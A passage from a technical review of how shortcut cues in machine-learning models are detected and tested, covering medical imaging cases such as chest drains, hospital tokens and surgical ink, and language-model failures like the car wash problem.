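On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the researchers expected to find gender as a shortcut for hair colour, but the method picked out clothing, jewellery and neckties. A patch cannot contain gender itself, but these items are plausible local signs of it. The model may also have relied little on gender, since its worst-group accuracy was already above 90%.

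### Working back from the model's mistakes

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look for cues in a trained model's errors. They need the correct answers for a set of audit pictures but no labels for the cue. They cut the pictures that the model assigns to each class into patches and factorise the activations into about ten concepts per class. For each error, they then calculate how the activations would have to change to make the correct answer more likely.

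Suppose the chest-drain model misses a collapsed lung on a film without a drain. The film already shows the lung's edge, so the correction may add "drain" to the activations. On a film with a drain but no collapsed lung, the correction may remove it. A concept's bias score is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(E_{\text{FN}} + E_{\text{FP}})$$

where $E_{\text{FN}}$ is the share of missed cases in which the correction switches the concept on, minus the share in which it switches it off. $E_{\text{FP}}$ is the share of false positives in which the correction switches the concept off, minus the share in which it switches it on. If the net shares for "drain" were 70% and 60%, its score would be 0.65, above the researchers' threshold of 0.55.

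The method assumes that missed cases contain the real evidence. If the model missed a collapsed lung because the collapse was very small, the correction might add "lung edge", and a legitimate concept would get a high score.

On Waterbirds, a benchmark in which the water or land behind a bird usually matches its type, concepts above the threshold represented backgrounds. Their most typical patches were on average more than 80% background. The method also produced false alarms in models trained on digits whose colours were unrelated to the answer, flagging an average of 1.4 or 2.1 concepts per model, depending on the audit pictures. No score in those models exceeded 0.7, so a stricter threshold would have removed these false alarms, at the risk of missing real cues.

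On CelebA, the flagged concepts included hair length, lips and eye make-up, and no concept's correlation with gender exceeded 0.4. Vitry and colleagues say this is because gender is spread across the face, so a method based on patches of one size cannot capture it as one concept.

The method also needs enough errors, and an accurate model may make too few. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), which also searches difficult pictures for cues, describes a benchmark whose validation pictures all came from familiar locations, not the unfamiliar ones where the shortcut would fail. The model made at most five errors per class on these pictures.

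### Locating a cue that people cannot see

A radiologist may not be able to point to what reveals a patient's sex on a chest film. Achara and colleagues designed OSCAR for such cues. It compares the audited model with a model that predicts sex and a model trained on balanced data. For each model, the analyst divides the films into a grid and takes each square's median rank across all films. OSCAR then calculates the partial correlation between the audited model's ranking and the sex predictor's, controlling for the balanced model's ranking. The result is 0 if no similarity remains after this adjustment and 1 if the remaining match is perfect.

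For models trained on data in which sex or gender almost determined the answer, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 across face photographs, chest films and brain scans. As the researchers made the training data more balanced, it fell towards zero on chest films and became negative on faces. A probe for sex would not have detected this change, since its AUROC on chest films was 0.924 for the most biased ResNet-50 model and 0.909 for the balanced one.

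The face maps highlighted the lower face, while the chest maps were diffuse, perhaps because breast tissue casts a shadow over much of the film. So OSCAR can detect a pattern that nobody can see on a single film, but only for an attribute that somebody has named and labelled. For example, it locates the cues associated with sex but would not reveal that a model used an unrecorded scanner setting. It also requires aligned images and can miss a cue that matters only in a small subgroup.

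In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) search for cues without naming an attribute. They remove one piece of the picture at a time, which amounts to a counterfactual test at every location. This would probably miss a cue spread across the picture, because the remaining pieces would still contain it.

### How much work is left for people

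| Method | What a person must do | Cues it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| SpRAy on pixels | Interpret every group | Diffuse cues, or objects that move around |
| Reveal2Revise | Judge odd groups, check retrieved pictures and choose what to remove | Dominant cues, if the search covers only outliers; cues that example pictures do not make clear |
| Kuhn and colleagues | Choose a description, or trust the automatic rule | Diffuse cues, and some cues when there are several |
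| Vitry and colleagues | Interpret the flagged patches | Diffuse cues, and cues that cause few errors in the audit set |
| OSCAR | Name and label an attribute beforehand, then interpret the map | Cues unrelated to that attribute |

Newer methods automate more of the naming. *S²COPE* (2026) produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" for the coloured patches in skin pictures without being given any information about them. Labels for the patches were still used to select which groups of concepts to filter out. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) also tries to automate the judgement of whether a feature is spurious. It classes a feature as spurious if the model relies on it but the feature rarely accompanies the class in an unbiased environment. Somebody must still decide which environment is unbiased, and a rare feature can be excellent evidence when it appears.

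Shortcuts can also overlap with real evidence, so that no patch or region belongs to only one of them. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) found this in some datasets and models. Its groups still helped identify small sets of pictures containing a large share of the errors, and a human reviewer could start with those.

### What a flag is worth

Most candidate cues are harmless, so even a good screen can produce more false alarms than discoveries. Suppose, using invented figures, that a method proposes 200 candidates, of which 10 are real shortcuts. A concept-based screen flags 80% of the real shortcuts and 10% of the other candidates. A counterfactual test of each flagged candidate then confirms 90% of the real shortcuts and 5% of the others.

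| Stage | Real shortcuts left | Harmless candidates left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 10 | 190 | 5% |
| After the screen | 8 | 19 | 30% |
| After the counterfactual test | 7.2 | about 1 | 88% |

Only 30% of the candidates that the screen flags are real shortcuts. After the second test, most of the remaining candidates are real, but the two tests together miss almost 3 of the 10 shortcuts. They also miss any shortcut that was not among the 200 candidates.

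Testing all 200 candidates directly would find 9 real shortcuts and produce 9.5 false alarms. The screen reduces the number of counterfactual tests from 200 to 27 and removes most of the false alarms, but it finds about two fewer real shortcuts. It is worth using if each test needs careful editing by a radiologist, but not if a program can make the edits in seconds.

The calculation assumes that the two tests err independently, but a drain that overlaps the signs of a collapsed lung can mislead both a concept score and an edit. If the counterfactual test wrongly confirmed 30% of the screen's false alarms instead of 5%, about 6 false alarms would remain, and only 56% of the confirmed candidates would be real. Both tests can also miss the same cue, such as brightness, which is hard to describe with patches and impossible to mask.

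*Peel, Don't Whack* uses this combination, proposing cues and then testing them by intervention. Given class labels, it proposed the right candidates on four of six benchmarks in each of three runs by a strict count, and on five or six by a more lenient one. The first round of interventions confirmed all the true shortcuts on only one of three datasets by the strict count, though the lenient count gave two or three. Some candidates came from a language model that summarised captions, which suggested pirate-themed settings on a bird benchmark. It never suggested gender on CelebA because its instructions excluded the identity of the person in the picture.

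### Repair as a further check

If a flagged cue really misleads a model, suppressing it should help the group that the cue harms. A rise in worst-group accuracy therefore supports the diagnosis, especially if suppressing something at random does not help as much. Vitry and colleagues removed the flagged concepts from the activations, and Achara and colleagues reduced the weight of the flagged regions. Both compared the results with random choices:

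| Task | Worst-group accuracy before | Flagged cue suppressed | Random suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, Vitry and colleagues | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| Blond hair, Vitry and colleagues | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Coloured digits, Vitry and colleagues | 31.2% | 15.0–30.4% | 4.6–19.1% |
| Blond hair, Achara and colleagues (ResNet-50) | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| Fluid around the lungs, Achara and colleagues (ResNet-50) | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
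| Fluid around the lungs, Achara and colleagues (InceptionV3) | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

The Waterbirds result and the first ResNet-50 result provide strong support. The digit models relied on colour and the flagged concepts represented it, but suppressing those concepts lowered worst-group accuracy, so a correct diagnosis can fail the check. Vitry and colleagues suggest that colour and shape shared directions, so removing one damaged the other. Random suppression did even more harm, which makes it a fairer comparison than the untouched model.

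A successful repair shows that suppressing something helped, but it does not prove what that something was either. In the hair-colour task, accuracy rose even though the flagged concepts matched gender only weakly. Suppressing a direction also removes anything else it encodes, which may explain the improvement.

A lower concept score is much weaker evidence that a repair has worked than better accuracy on pictures with the cue. Pahde and colleagues retrained models with a penalty on sensitivity along the planted cue's CAV. In a ResNet-50 skin-cancer model, accuracy on pictures with the cue rose from 28% to 76%. In a vision transformer trained for the same task, the penalty reduced the average sensitivity from 1.47 to 0.00, but accuracy on those pictures rose only from 27% to 31%. The transformer had stopped responding along the measured direction but still made nearly all the same errors,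 presumably because the cue reached the output in other ways.

Researchers can measure worst-group accuracy only after someone has recognised the cue and labelled which pictures contain it. Delzer and Bender found that all but one of the repair methods they compared need such labels too. They also had to choose arbitrary cutoffs for cues such as background colour and object size, which have no natural division into present and absent.

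Suppressing one cue can also make a model depend on another, as Kuhn and colleagues saw on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy may then hardly change even though the auditor correctly identified the first cue, and the auditor has to search again on the repaired model.

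## How published shortcut cases were found

Researchers have found shortcuts in published models by testing the models at other hospitals, comparing matched patients, drawing on skin with a surgical pen and reviewing errors film by film. They did not use TCAV scores in any of the eight discoveries described here. Usually they noticed an odd result before they identified the cue, so any claim that a concept score would have revealed the cue sooner is made in hindsight.

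### Testing at another hospital

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays to train and test networks that detect pneumonia. The X-rays came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. They found this drop in a simulated screening task, before any deployment.

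The cue was the hospital a film came from. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's films and 1.2% of NIH's. About 91% of the positive films came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of the negative ones came from NIH. AUROC is the chance that a random positive film scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. A model that used only the hospital would therefore rank 73% of such pairs correctly and tie on another 25%, for an AUROC of about 0.86. When Zech and colleagues tried such a model on the test films, its AUROC was 0.861.

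A separate network correctly identified which hospital a film came from for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai films. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of a film were especially informative, but the network could identify the hospital without them. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH film were each enough for the network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

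Zech and colleagues tested whether pneumonia models exploit this information by building training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. With a pneumonia rate of 5% at both, the model scored 0.739 on new films from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on films with the same imbalance and 0.641 in Indiana. Because the researchers changed only the correlation between hospital and pneumonia, this is much better evidence of reliance than the original drop.

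The original drop is also easy to misread, because it reflects an inflated 0.931 rather than worse performance in Indiana. When the jointly trained model was scored on each training hospital separately, so that recognising the hospital could not help, its AUROC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, no better than in Indiana. Anyone who knew which hospital each film came from could have discovered this without outside data. The Indiana test was imprecise, because only 39 of its films were positive. Two of the study's five comparisons between hospitals showed no significant drop, and both used the Indiana films.

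Training at a single hospital might not have removed the problem. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient films from its emergency department's with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its films with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the films by hand.

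### When the outside test is not enough

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported models that could detect the disease on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt models of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their positive X-rays came from scientific papers and websites and their negative ones from the NIH, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. The models lost about half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. Although the Spanish X-rays all came from one region, models trained on them also did much worse on the first collection.

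The outside test did not show what caused the problem. Heat maps often highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, and the position of the shoulders. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee then swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative film. The swap raised the model's log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative film by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million. It divided the positive film's odds by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive film's odds more than the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative film's odds more.

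They also warned that a model can pass a test on data from other hospitals and still use a shortcut. Some differences in patient positioning appeared in both collections, so a model that relied on them would keep part of its score at the new hospitals. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body at hospitals where they had not been trained. If sicker patients are X-rayed differently at every hospital, that difference will help a model at new hospitals too.

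### Matched patients

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, found a shortcut without using another hospital's films. Their network, also a research model, detected hip fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. A second network identified the scanner model perfectly. To see how much such information mattered, they compared the 207 fractures in the test set with normal films chosen in four ways:

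| Normal films chosen | AUROC | Normal films wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 | 23% |
| To match age and sex | 0.76 | 34% |
| To match all patient traits, such as a recent fall | 0.67 | 45% |
| To match the circumstances of the scan as well | 0.52 | 63% |

The model consistently caught between 74% and 78% of fractures, but it could no longer identify normal films as normal when they were taken in circumstances where fractures are common. After full matching, it did no better than guessing.

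Scanner type was one of the 14 hospital variables, which also included the department and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority. The experiment therefore does not isolate the scanner's contribution. A network could partly predict the priority label from the film (0.79), so a doctor's suspicion of a fracture may have left traces in the image.

Matching has an advantage over editing because every film is real. But it works only for recorded variables, and it used just 411 of the 5,970 test films. It might also select unusually difficult normal films, which would lower the performance even of a model that doesn't use shortcuts. Badgeley and colleagues partly addressed this objection by running the same test on a hip-fracture model from Adelaide, whose AUROC was 0.99 with or without matching. Fewer variables were available for that model, so its test may have been easier.

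### Changing the picture

Doctors often mark suspicious moles with a violet surgical pen. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested how this ink affected a melanoma-detection network already approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 130 lesions before and after marking the skin. The network wrongly flagged 17 of the 107 benign lesions as melanoma without ink and 58 with it, so its specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%.

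The classifier's AUROC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, because ink tended to raise the scores of melanomas as well as benign lesions, which preserved much of the ranking. But far more benign lesions crossed the fixed threshold that doctors would use, so an audit that reported only AUROC would have made the problem look small.

When the researchers also cropped the ink out of the marked photographs, specificity rose to 97.2%, higher than in the photographs that never had any ink. Cropping must have changed something besides the ink, perhaps by removing the surrounding skin or enlarging the lesion, so drawing on the skin isolated the ink's effect better. The researchers suspect that markings were more common among the melanomas in the training images. That would explain the shortcut, but the experiment did not test it.

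The horse-photo tag is a similar case, but no product was involved. Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed the tag when they compared heat maps from two models that both did well on a public benchmark of 9,963 pictures. One model's heat maps were concentrated on the horse and rider, and the other's on the corner with the tag. Cutting out the tag weakened the second model's "horse" output but barely changed the first model's. Searching the pictures could have revealed the tags, but not which model used them. The evidence is the change in outputs, with no figure for accuracy on pictures without tags.

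### Letting dermatologists name the cue

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, audited five classifiers of skin lesions without starting from a suspected cue. Two of the classifiers were phone apps already available to consumers. For each classifier, they trained an image generator to produce two versions of a photograph, one that the classifier scored as more benign and one it scored as more malignant. Two dermatologists then independently examined thousands of these pairs in random order, without knowing which version was which, and described the differences in their own words.

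The most frequent difference for every classifier was darker pigmentation in the lesion, a cue dermatologists also use. Rahman and colleagues found a similar result in 2026 with a different method. Raising their generator's pigmentation setting increased the melanoma output of all 21 classifiers they had trained on two large datasets. But the dermatologists also noticed differences in the surrounding skin, including texture, hair and colour. In 42% of the pairs for one classifier, one version had pinker skin.

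DeGrave, Cai and colleagues shifted the colour of 20,260 photographs to test the effect of a pink tint, one of the few attributes that a program can change by itself. Pinker images received more benign scores from one classifier and more malignant scores from one of the phone apps, as the generated pairs had suggested. The largest average change in output was 0.17. The researchers could not confirm most of the other attributes this way, and they did not measure how many wrong diagnoses the tint causes. All five classifiers performed unsatisfactorily on photographs from Stanford's clinics, but those photographs also included rarer diseases and a wider range of skin tones.

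The more malignant version in each pair also often had darker skin around the lesion. The difference could reflect the lighting or the patient's skin tone, and the generator may have mixed the two. Either would be a concern, since cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

### The chest drain in real films

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), a radiologist reviewed the errors of a research model trained on NIH chest X-rays. Many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain. The radiologist labelled the drains in the test set and found them in 80% of the collapsed-lung cases. The model's AUROC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without, a gap not visible in its overall AUROC of 0.87.

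These figures are not fully consistent. If both groups had been compared with the same negative films, the overall AUROC would be the weighted average of the two groups' values, about 0.91, so the comparison must have differed in some way. The gap between the groups is large enough that this discrepancy probably doesn't change the conclusion. The gap matters clinically because an untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually much less dangerous.

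The gap alone does not prove that the model uses the drain, since drained lungs might be easier to recognise for another reason. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) also reports that models were more confident of a collapsed lung on films with drains even when there was no collapse. This is harder to explain without the drain, but it still compares different patients. The best causal evidence comes from the edited films of Pérez-García and colleagues, in which another classifier usually still labelled the film positive after the collapsed lung had been edited out and only the drain left in.

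Testing at a second hospital could easily miss this shortcut, because doctors there use drains too. Zech and colleagues make the same general point about cues that result from treatment. The drain is evidence only of a collapse that someone has already found, so a useful test has to separate patients by whether treatment has started.

Clustering could have helped the radiologist. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the positive films by their activations, drains appeared on 17% of films in a cluster with many errors and 84% of films in a cluster with few. The method needed no information about drains, but someone still had to inspect the clusters and recognise the difference. On bone X-rays, the same method failed to separate films with metal implants from those without, as implants appeared on 29% of films in one cluster and 26% in the other.

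A clinician can also name the cue before anyone trains the model. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), a clinician told an AI coding agent that drains might become a shortcut and asked it to reduce the model's dependence on them. The resulting model depended on drains much less. This approach requires knowing the cue in advance, and the clinician could know this one because earlier researchers had published it.

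A model can perform poorly on a subgroup without relying on a shortcut. The Adelaide hip model that still performed well under matching caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones, presumably because subtle fractures are hard to see. A model can also score lower on a subgroup because its members have different diseases. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by giving every demographic group the same mix of findings and correct answers before comparing them.

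### Asthma and the effect of treatment

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but a simpler system that produced readable rules had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

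Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that asthma patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk of death below the average. The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned to associate asthma with lower risk. They could have corrected this, but they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained, so before the planned clinical trial they chose a less accurate model that people could read.

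An example with invented figures shows why ordinary testing would have missed the danger. Suppose pneumonia kills 11% of patients without asthma. Among patients with asthma, it kills 6% of those in intensive care and 25% of those sent home. If 95% of the asthma patients go to intensive care, about 7% of them die. A model that predicts 7% is accurate under the hospital's current practice. If the hospital sends these patients home because their predicted risk is low, 25% will die.

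The 7% would hold in past records and in those from any other hospital that treats asthma patients the same way, so removing the pattern would make the model appear less accurate on them. Caruana (2022) comments that the model suits a health insurer as it is but needs repair before it is used to guide treatment. An insurer needs to predict what will happen under existing care, but a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know what would happen without that care.

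Treatment changes the model's input in the drain case, by adding an object to the film after the diagnosis, and changes the outcome the model learns to predict in the asthma case. A drain should therefore count for very little in a patient who has just arrived, but asthma should raise the predicted risk a lot instead of lowering it. Setting asthma's weight to zero would treat asthma patients as average, which is still too optimistic. Caruana and colleagues suggest that an expert could instead redraw the effect so that asthma raises the risk, although the expert would have to decide by how much.

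A counterfactual test would be easy to run here, because changing one entry in a patient's record leaves everything else the same. Both this test and a properly working concept score would show that asthma lowers the predicted risk. Neither could show that this is dangerous, because recognizing the danger took medical knowledge about how asthma patients are treated.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that adds up a separate, visible effect for each input and for some pairs of inputs. On data from 14,199 patients, it was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (an AUROC of 0.857 against 0.843) and again learned the asthma pattern. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly for the same reason. A missing blood test also lowered the predicted risk, probably because doctors had not ordered it for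 patients who seemed healthy.

In the missing-test case, the model learned from a doctor's judgement. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) argues that this is a general problem with health records, which contain clinicians' conclusions and actions as well as the patient's condition. It recommends a separate evaluation for any model that hospitals intend to use before clinicians have recognised the patient's condition.

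### Would other methods have found these cues?

In the table below, "shown" marks a result that researchers obtained in the case itself or, for the chest drain, in a related model; all other entries are inferences. If the cue had been missing from the concept list, TCAV would probably not have revealed it in any of the image cases, as in the experiments of Adebayo and colleagues. The third column therefore covers methods that can point to an unlisted cue.

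| Case | Concept score, cue on the list | Method that needs no list | Counterfactual edit | Data from another site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, hospital | Probably, with a high risk of false alarms | Perhaps clustering | Partial: tokens are easy to swap, but the whole film identifies the hospital | Yes (shown), though imprecisely |
| Hip fracture, scanner and circumstances | Probably for the scanner, doubtful for the rest | Clustering separated the scanners (shown), but not whether the model used them | Hard | Unclear |
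| Melanoma, ink | Probably | Heat maps pointed to the ink (shown) | Yes (shown) | Only if doctors there mark fewer moles |
| Collapsed lung, drain | Probably, with a risk of false alarms | Clustering separated the drains (shown) | Yes (shown) | Probably not |
| COVID-19, markers and positioning | Probably for the markers | Heat maps and generated images (shown) | Yes (shown) | Partly (shown) |
| Horse, source tag | Probably | Heat maps (shown) | Yes (shown) | Probably, if the pictures had no tags |
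| Pneumonia deaths, asthma | Yes: people read the rule itself (shown) | Not needed, since every input had a name | Yes, by changing one entry | Probably not |
| Skin lesions, pink tint | Doubtful | Generated pairs and dermatologists (shown) | Yes (shown) | Scores were lower (shown), but the cause was unclear |

The entries marked "probably" in the second column are based on experiments with planted cues, in which TCAV detected a tag and a stripe but missed a blurred background. Ink and source tags resemble the tag and stripe, while a pink tint resembles the blurred background. TCAV can also fail on named clinical features. Rahman and colleagues tested it on 16 control classifiers, each trained to detect one of four such features, and it identified the right feature for only 11.

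False alarms are harder to judge because most of these studies concern a model that did use the cue. The Adelaide hip model is an exception. It passed the matched test, and researchers appear to have cleared it without needing a concept score. Its activations probably also identify the scanner, so a concept score might have flagged it.

Data from other hospitals help least when the cue comes from a medical practice they share. For a cue spread over the whole image, such as the scanner, matching films by scanner can partly replace editing them, since it requires only a record of which scanner took each film.

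### Cues that are missing from the published cases

These cases cannot show how common shortcuts are or what a typical one looks like. Almost every cue in the table is something a person can point to or describe in a few words. This may be because models tend to rely on such cues, or because researchers can only report cues they have recognised.

There is good evidence that models can detect cues that people cannot see or would not think of. Achara and colleagues cite research in which models predicted patients' race from several kinds of medical image, although experts could see no sign of it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that differences in sharpness and contrast separated the positive from the negative images in COVIDx, a popular public COVID-19 collection. Few radiologists would think of sharpness as a candidate concept. The same check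 showed neither difference in three other collections curated by medical professionals.

Tissue slides present a similar problem. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a test of 20 pathology models on image patches from 34 medical centres. Several models grouped the patches more by centre than by biology. This shows that the models encoded the centre, but not that they used it for diagnosis. The test also deliberately linked centre to diagnosis, and models in which technical cues were more accessible then made more errors. The cue in such a case may be a combination of staining, scanning and compression that has no ordinary name.

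Even the dermatology audit, which let experts write down anything they noticed, was limited to what they could see and describe. Its researchers acknowledge that it may have missed patterns specific to AI. They also had fewer models to choose from because the developers of several other classifiers declined to share them. Deployed systems may be under-represented among the published cases for the same reason.

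A dramatic failure is also easier to publish than a model that passes. The Adelaide hip model appears in the literature on shortcuts mainly as a comparison. A shortcut that works equally well at every hospital causes no drop in performance, so people find it only if they question the cue itself, as the pneumonia researchers did with asthma.

TCAV and counterfactual edits both need a named cue, so a collection of cues that people have already named makes both methods look better than they are. It also understates the value of methods that search a model's activations for unnamed patterns, which would be the most useful for the missing cases.

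*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that clustering a model's activations can also miss problems, because training encourages networks to discard irrelevant variations in the image. This objection is serious for failures such as those caused by a noisy scanner that makes the disease harder to see, but it is weaker for shortcuts, because a cue that affects the output must leave some trace in the activations. The trace may still be too faint or scattered to form a cluster, and if a cluster does form, a reviewer may see nothing that its X-rays have in common.

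## Salient cues in language models

A salient cue in a prompt can be a word, a number, the order of the options or a stated opinion. The BERT and RoBERTa classifiers that UNMASK tested had a fixed set of answers and a training set that researchers could search for correlations. General-purpose models have no fixed set of answers, and outsiders can rarely inspect their training data. When such a model follows a misleading cue, researchers usually have to infer from its errors that it learned a shortcut.

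Minimal pairs, which are pairs of prompts that differ in one fact, are much easier to produce than edited X-rays. But outsiders cannot see the activations of many leading models, so they cannot fit a CAV. Some of these models return only sampled text, without probabilities, so a tester has to run each prompt many times to detect an effect too small to change the usual answer.

### The car wash problem

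*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that in February 2026 a Mastodon user asked four assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. A short distance is a good reason to walk on most errands, so the rule "if it's near, walk" fits the definition of a shortcut.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, first published in March, studied six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They measured the log-odds of "walk" against "drive", and all six models preferred walking in every phrasing of the question. They then changed either the distance or the goal in three ways and compared the average effects:

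| Edit | New distance | New goal | Effect of distance relative to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | A blank | A blank | 1.3–37 times |
| Vaguer phrase | "not far from my home" | "take care of something" | 1.2–19 times |
| Opposite phrase | "100km away from my home" | "buy a coffee" | 8.7–38 times |

The first version of the paper reported only the last range, which comes from making the distance a thousand times longer. No edit to the goal is as large, so the ratio partly reflects the choice of words. A later revision treats the ratio as a rough ranking. It also adds a seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, which preferred driving in all six phrasings.

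Another test varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for the car wash and for a coffee shop. Driving to the car wash is the correct answer at any distance, but the six failing models recommended walking until the distance reached somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The goal had some effect, since their log-odds of walking were 2.0 to 10.1 lower on average for the car wash than for the coffee shop. This effect was seldom large enough to change the answer at short distances.

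Li and colleagues also blanked out single words, a form of token attribution. Words about washing pushed the model slightly towards driving, while "car" and "vehicle" pushed it towards walking, so the effects partly cancelled. The behavioural test had shown only that the goal as a whole had little effect. Token attribution suggests this is because the model responds to separate keywords without combining them to conclude that the car must be there. The evidence is limited because sentences with blanks are unusual input and the test did not examine the model's internals.

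### When minimal pairs are not minimal

To find out whether the problem was general, Li and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 500 prompts in which a cue such as closeness, speed or low cost conflicts with an unstated requirement. One prompt is about whether to carry a 500-pound safe upstairs or hire movers. The researchers ran 14 models ten times on each prompt, and no model got more than 75% of the prompts right all ten times.

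The revision warns that this total mixes different kinds of prompt. Separating them gives these averages:

| Prompts | Single answers correct | Correct all ten times |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement applies | 84.2% | 69.3% |
| The requirement has been removed | 73.9% | 51.2% |

In the first version, the researchers interpreted the lower scores in the second row as a sign that models often choose the more cautious option by default, without working out whether the requirement applies. But the pairs in that version differed in more than the requirement. In one, washing the car before a road trip became collecting a gift card for a friend's birthday. Only four of the 100 pairs they audited met their later standard for a minimal edit, and the pairs differed in length by 10.2 words on average. They therefore built 100 new pairs that differ by 0.25 words on average, and kept a pair only if human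 raters agreed that the edit changed which option was better.

Closer matching also showed that stronger cues lowered accuracy more. In the 19 scenarios that had strong, medium and weak versions of the same cue, accuracy was 70% with the strong cue, 76% with the medium cue and 84% with the weak cue. In the first version, stronger cues had not reliably lowered accuracy.

The revision also corrects the assessment of a proposed remedy, which is to tell the model to list the conditions for reaching the goal. This raised Llama 4 Scout's overall score on the strict measure from 51.2% to 57.8%, but lowered its score on prompts where the requirement applied from 66.9% to 57.0%. The improvement came from prompts without the requirement, which the remedy was not mainly meant to help.

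The surrounding prompt also affects whether a model answers correctly. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (March 2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly in all 100 trials with a structured set of instructions. When the same instructions were placed inside two longer prompts of the kind used in products, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other. A counterfactual test on a bare question can therefore misrepresent how a deployed system behaves.

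### Results on newer models

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 impossible requests whose many numbers made them look like calculation problems. Some involved lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water or carrying water in a slotted spoon. A model passed if it identified the problem and declined to produce a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 54.8%, up from 44.5% for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 41.2%. Eight of the 12 models scored below 30%.

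Wu and colleagues rewrote requests until a strong model failed and kept the ones that made it fail, so these failure rates don't represent everyday use. On 44% of requests, GLM-5.1 pointed out the problem and then did the task anyway, so not every failure came from overlooking it. When asked about the underlying fact without the misleading task, the models usually answered correctly, which suggests that they had the knowledge.

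Frontier models seem much more consistent on plain factual questions. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (October 2026) described a test in which models answered 20 factual questions, posed neutrally and with two irrelevant framings, 20 times each. Every frontier model kept to one position on at least 17 of the questions. A model can be consistent and still be wrong, however, and framing is unlikely to have much effect on a factual question if the model has learned the answer. The car wash problem, by contrast, requires an unprompted inference.

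Neither the car wash tests nor Wu and colleagues' benchmark covers GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. Successive Claude and GPT versions have improved, so these three models plausibly fail less often, but the results can't be used to estimate how often they fail.

### Models that know the answer and use the cue

A model can answer wrongly because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it follows a cue. To distinguish these causes, *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asked models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and also asked for each river's length separately. The tests covered ten kinds of quantity and ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Ranking by a model's own numbers gave the right answer substantially more often than asking the model to make the comparison.

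The researchers examined three cues: which name came first, which was better known, and which was more closely associated with words such as "longest". Famous things are often large, so fame is real evidence of size. The researchers selected questions in which every combination of the three cues and correct or incorrect numbers was equally common, to separate the cues from knowledge and from each other. For each cue, they then divided accuracy when the cue pointed to the right answer by accuracy when it pointed to the wrong one. A ratio of 1 means the cue makes no difference to accuracy.

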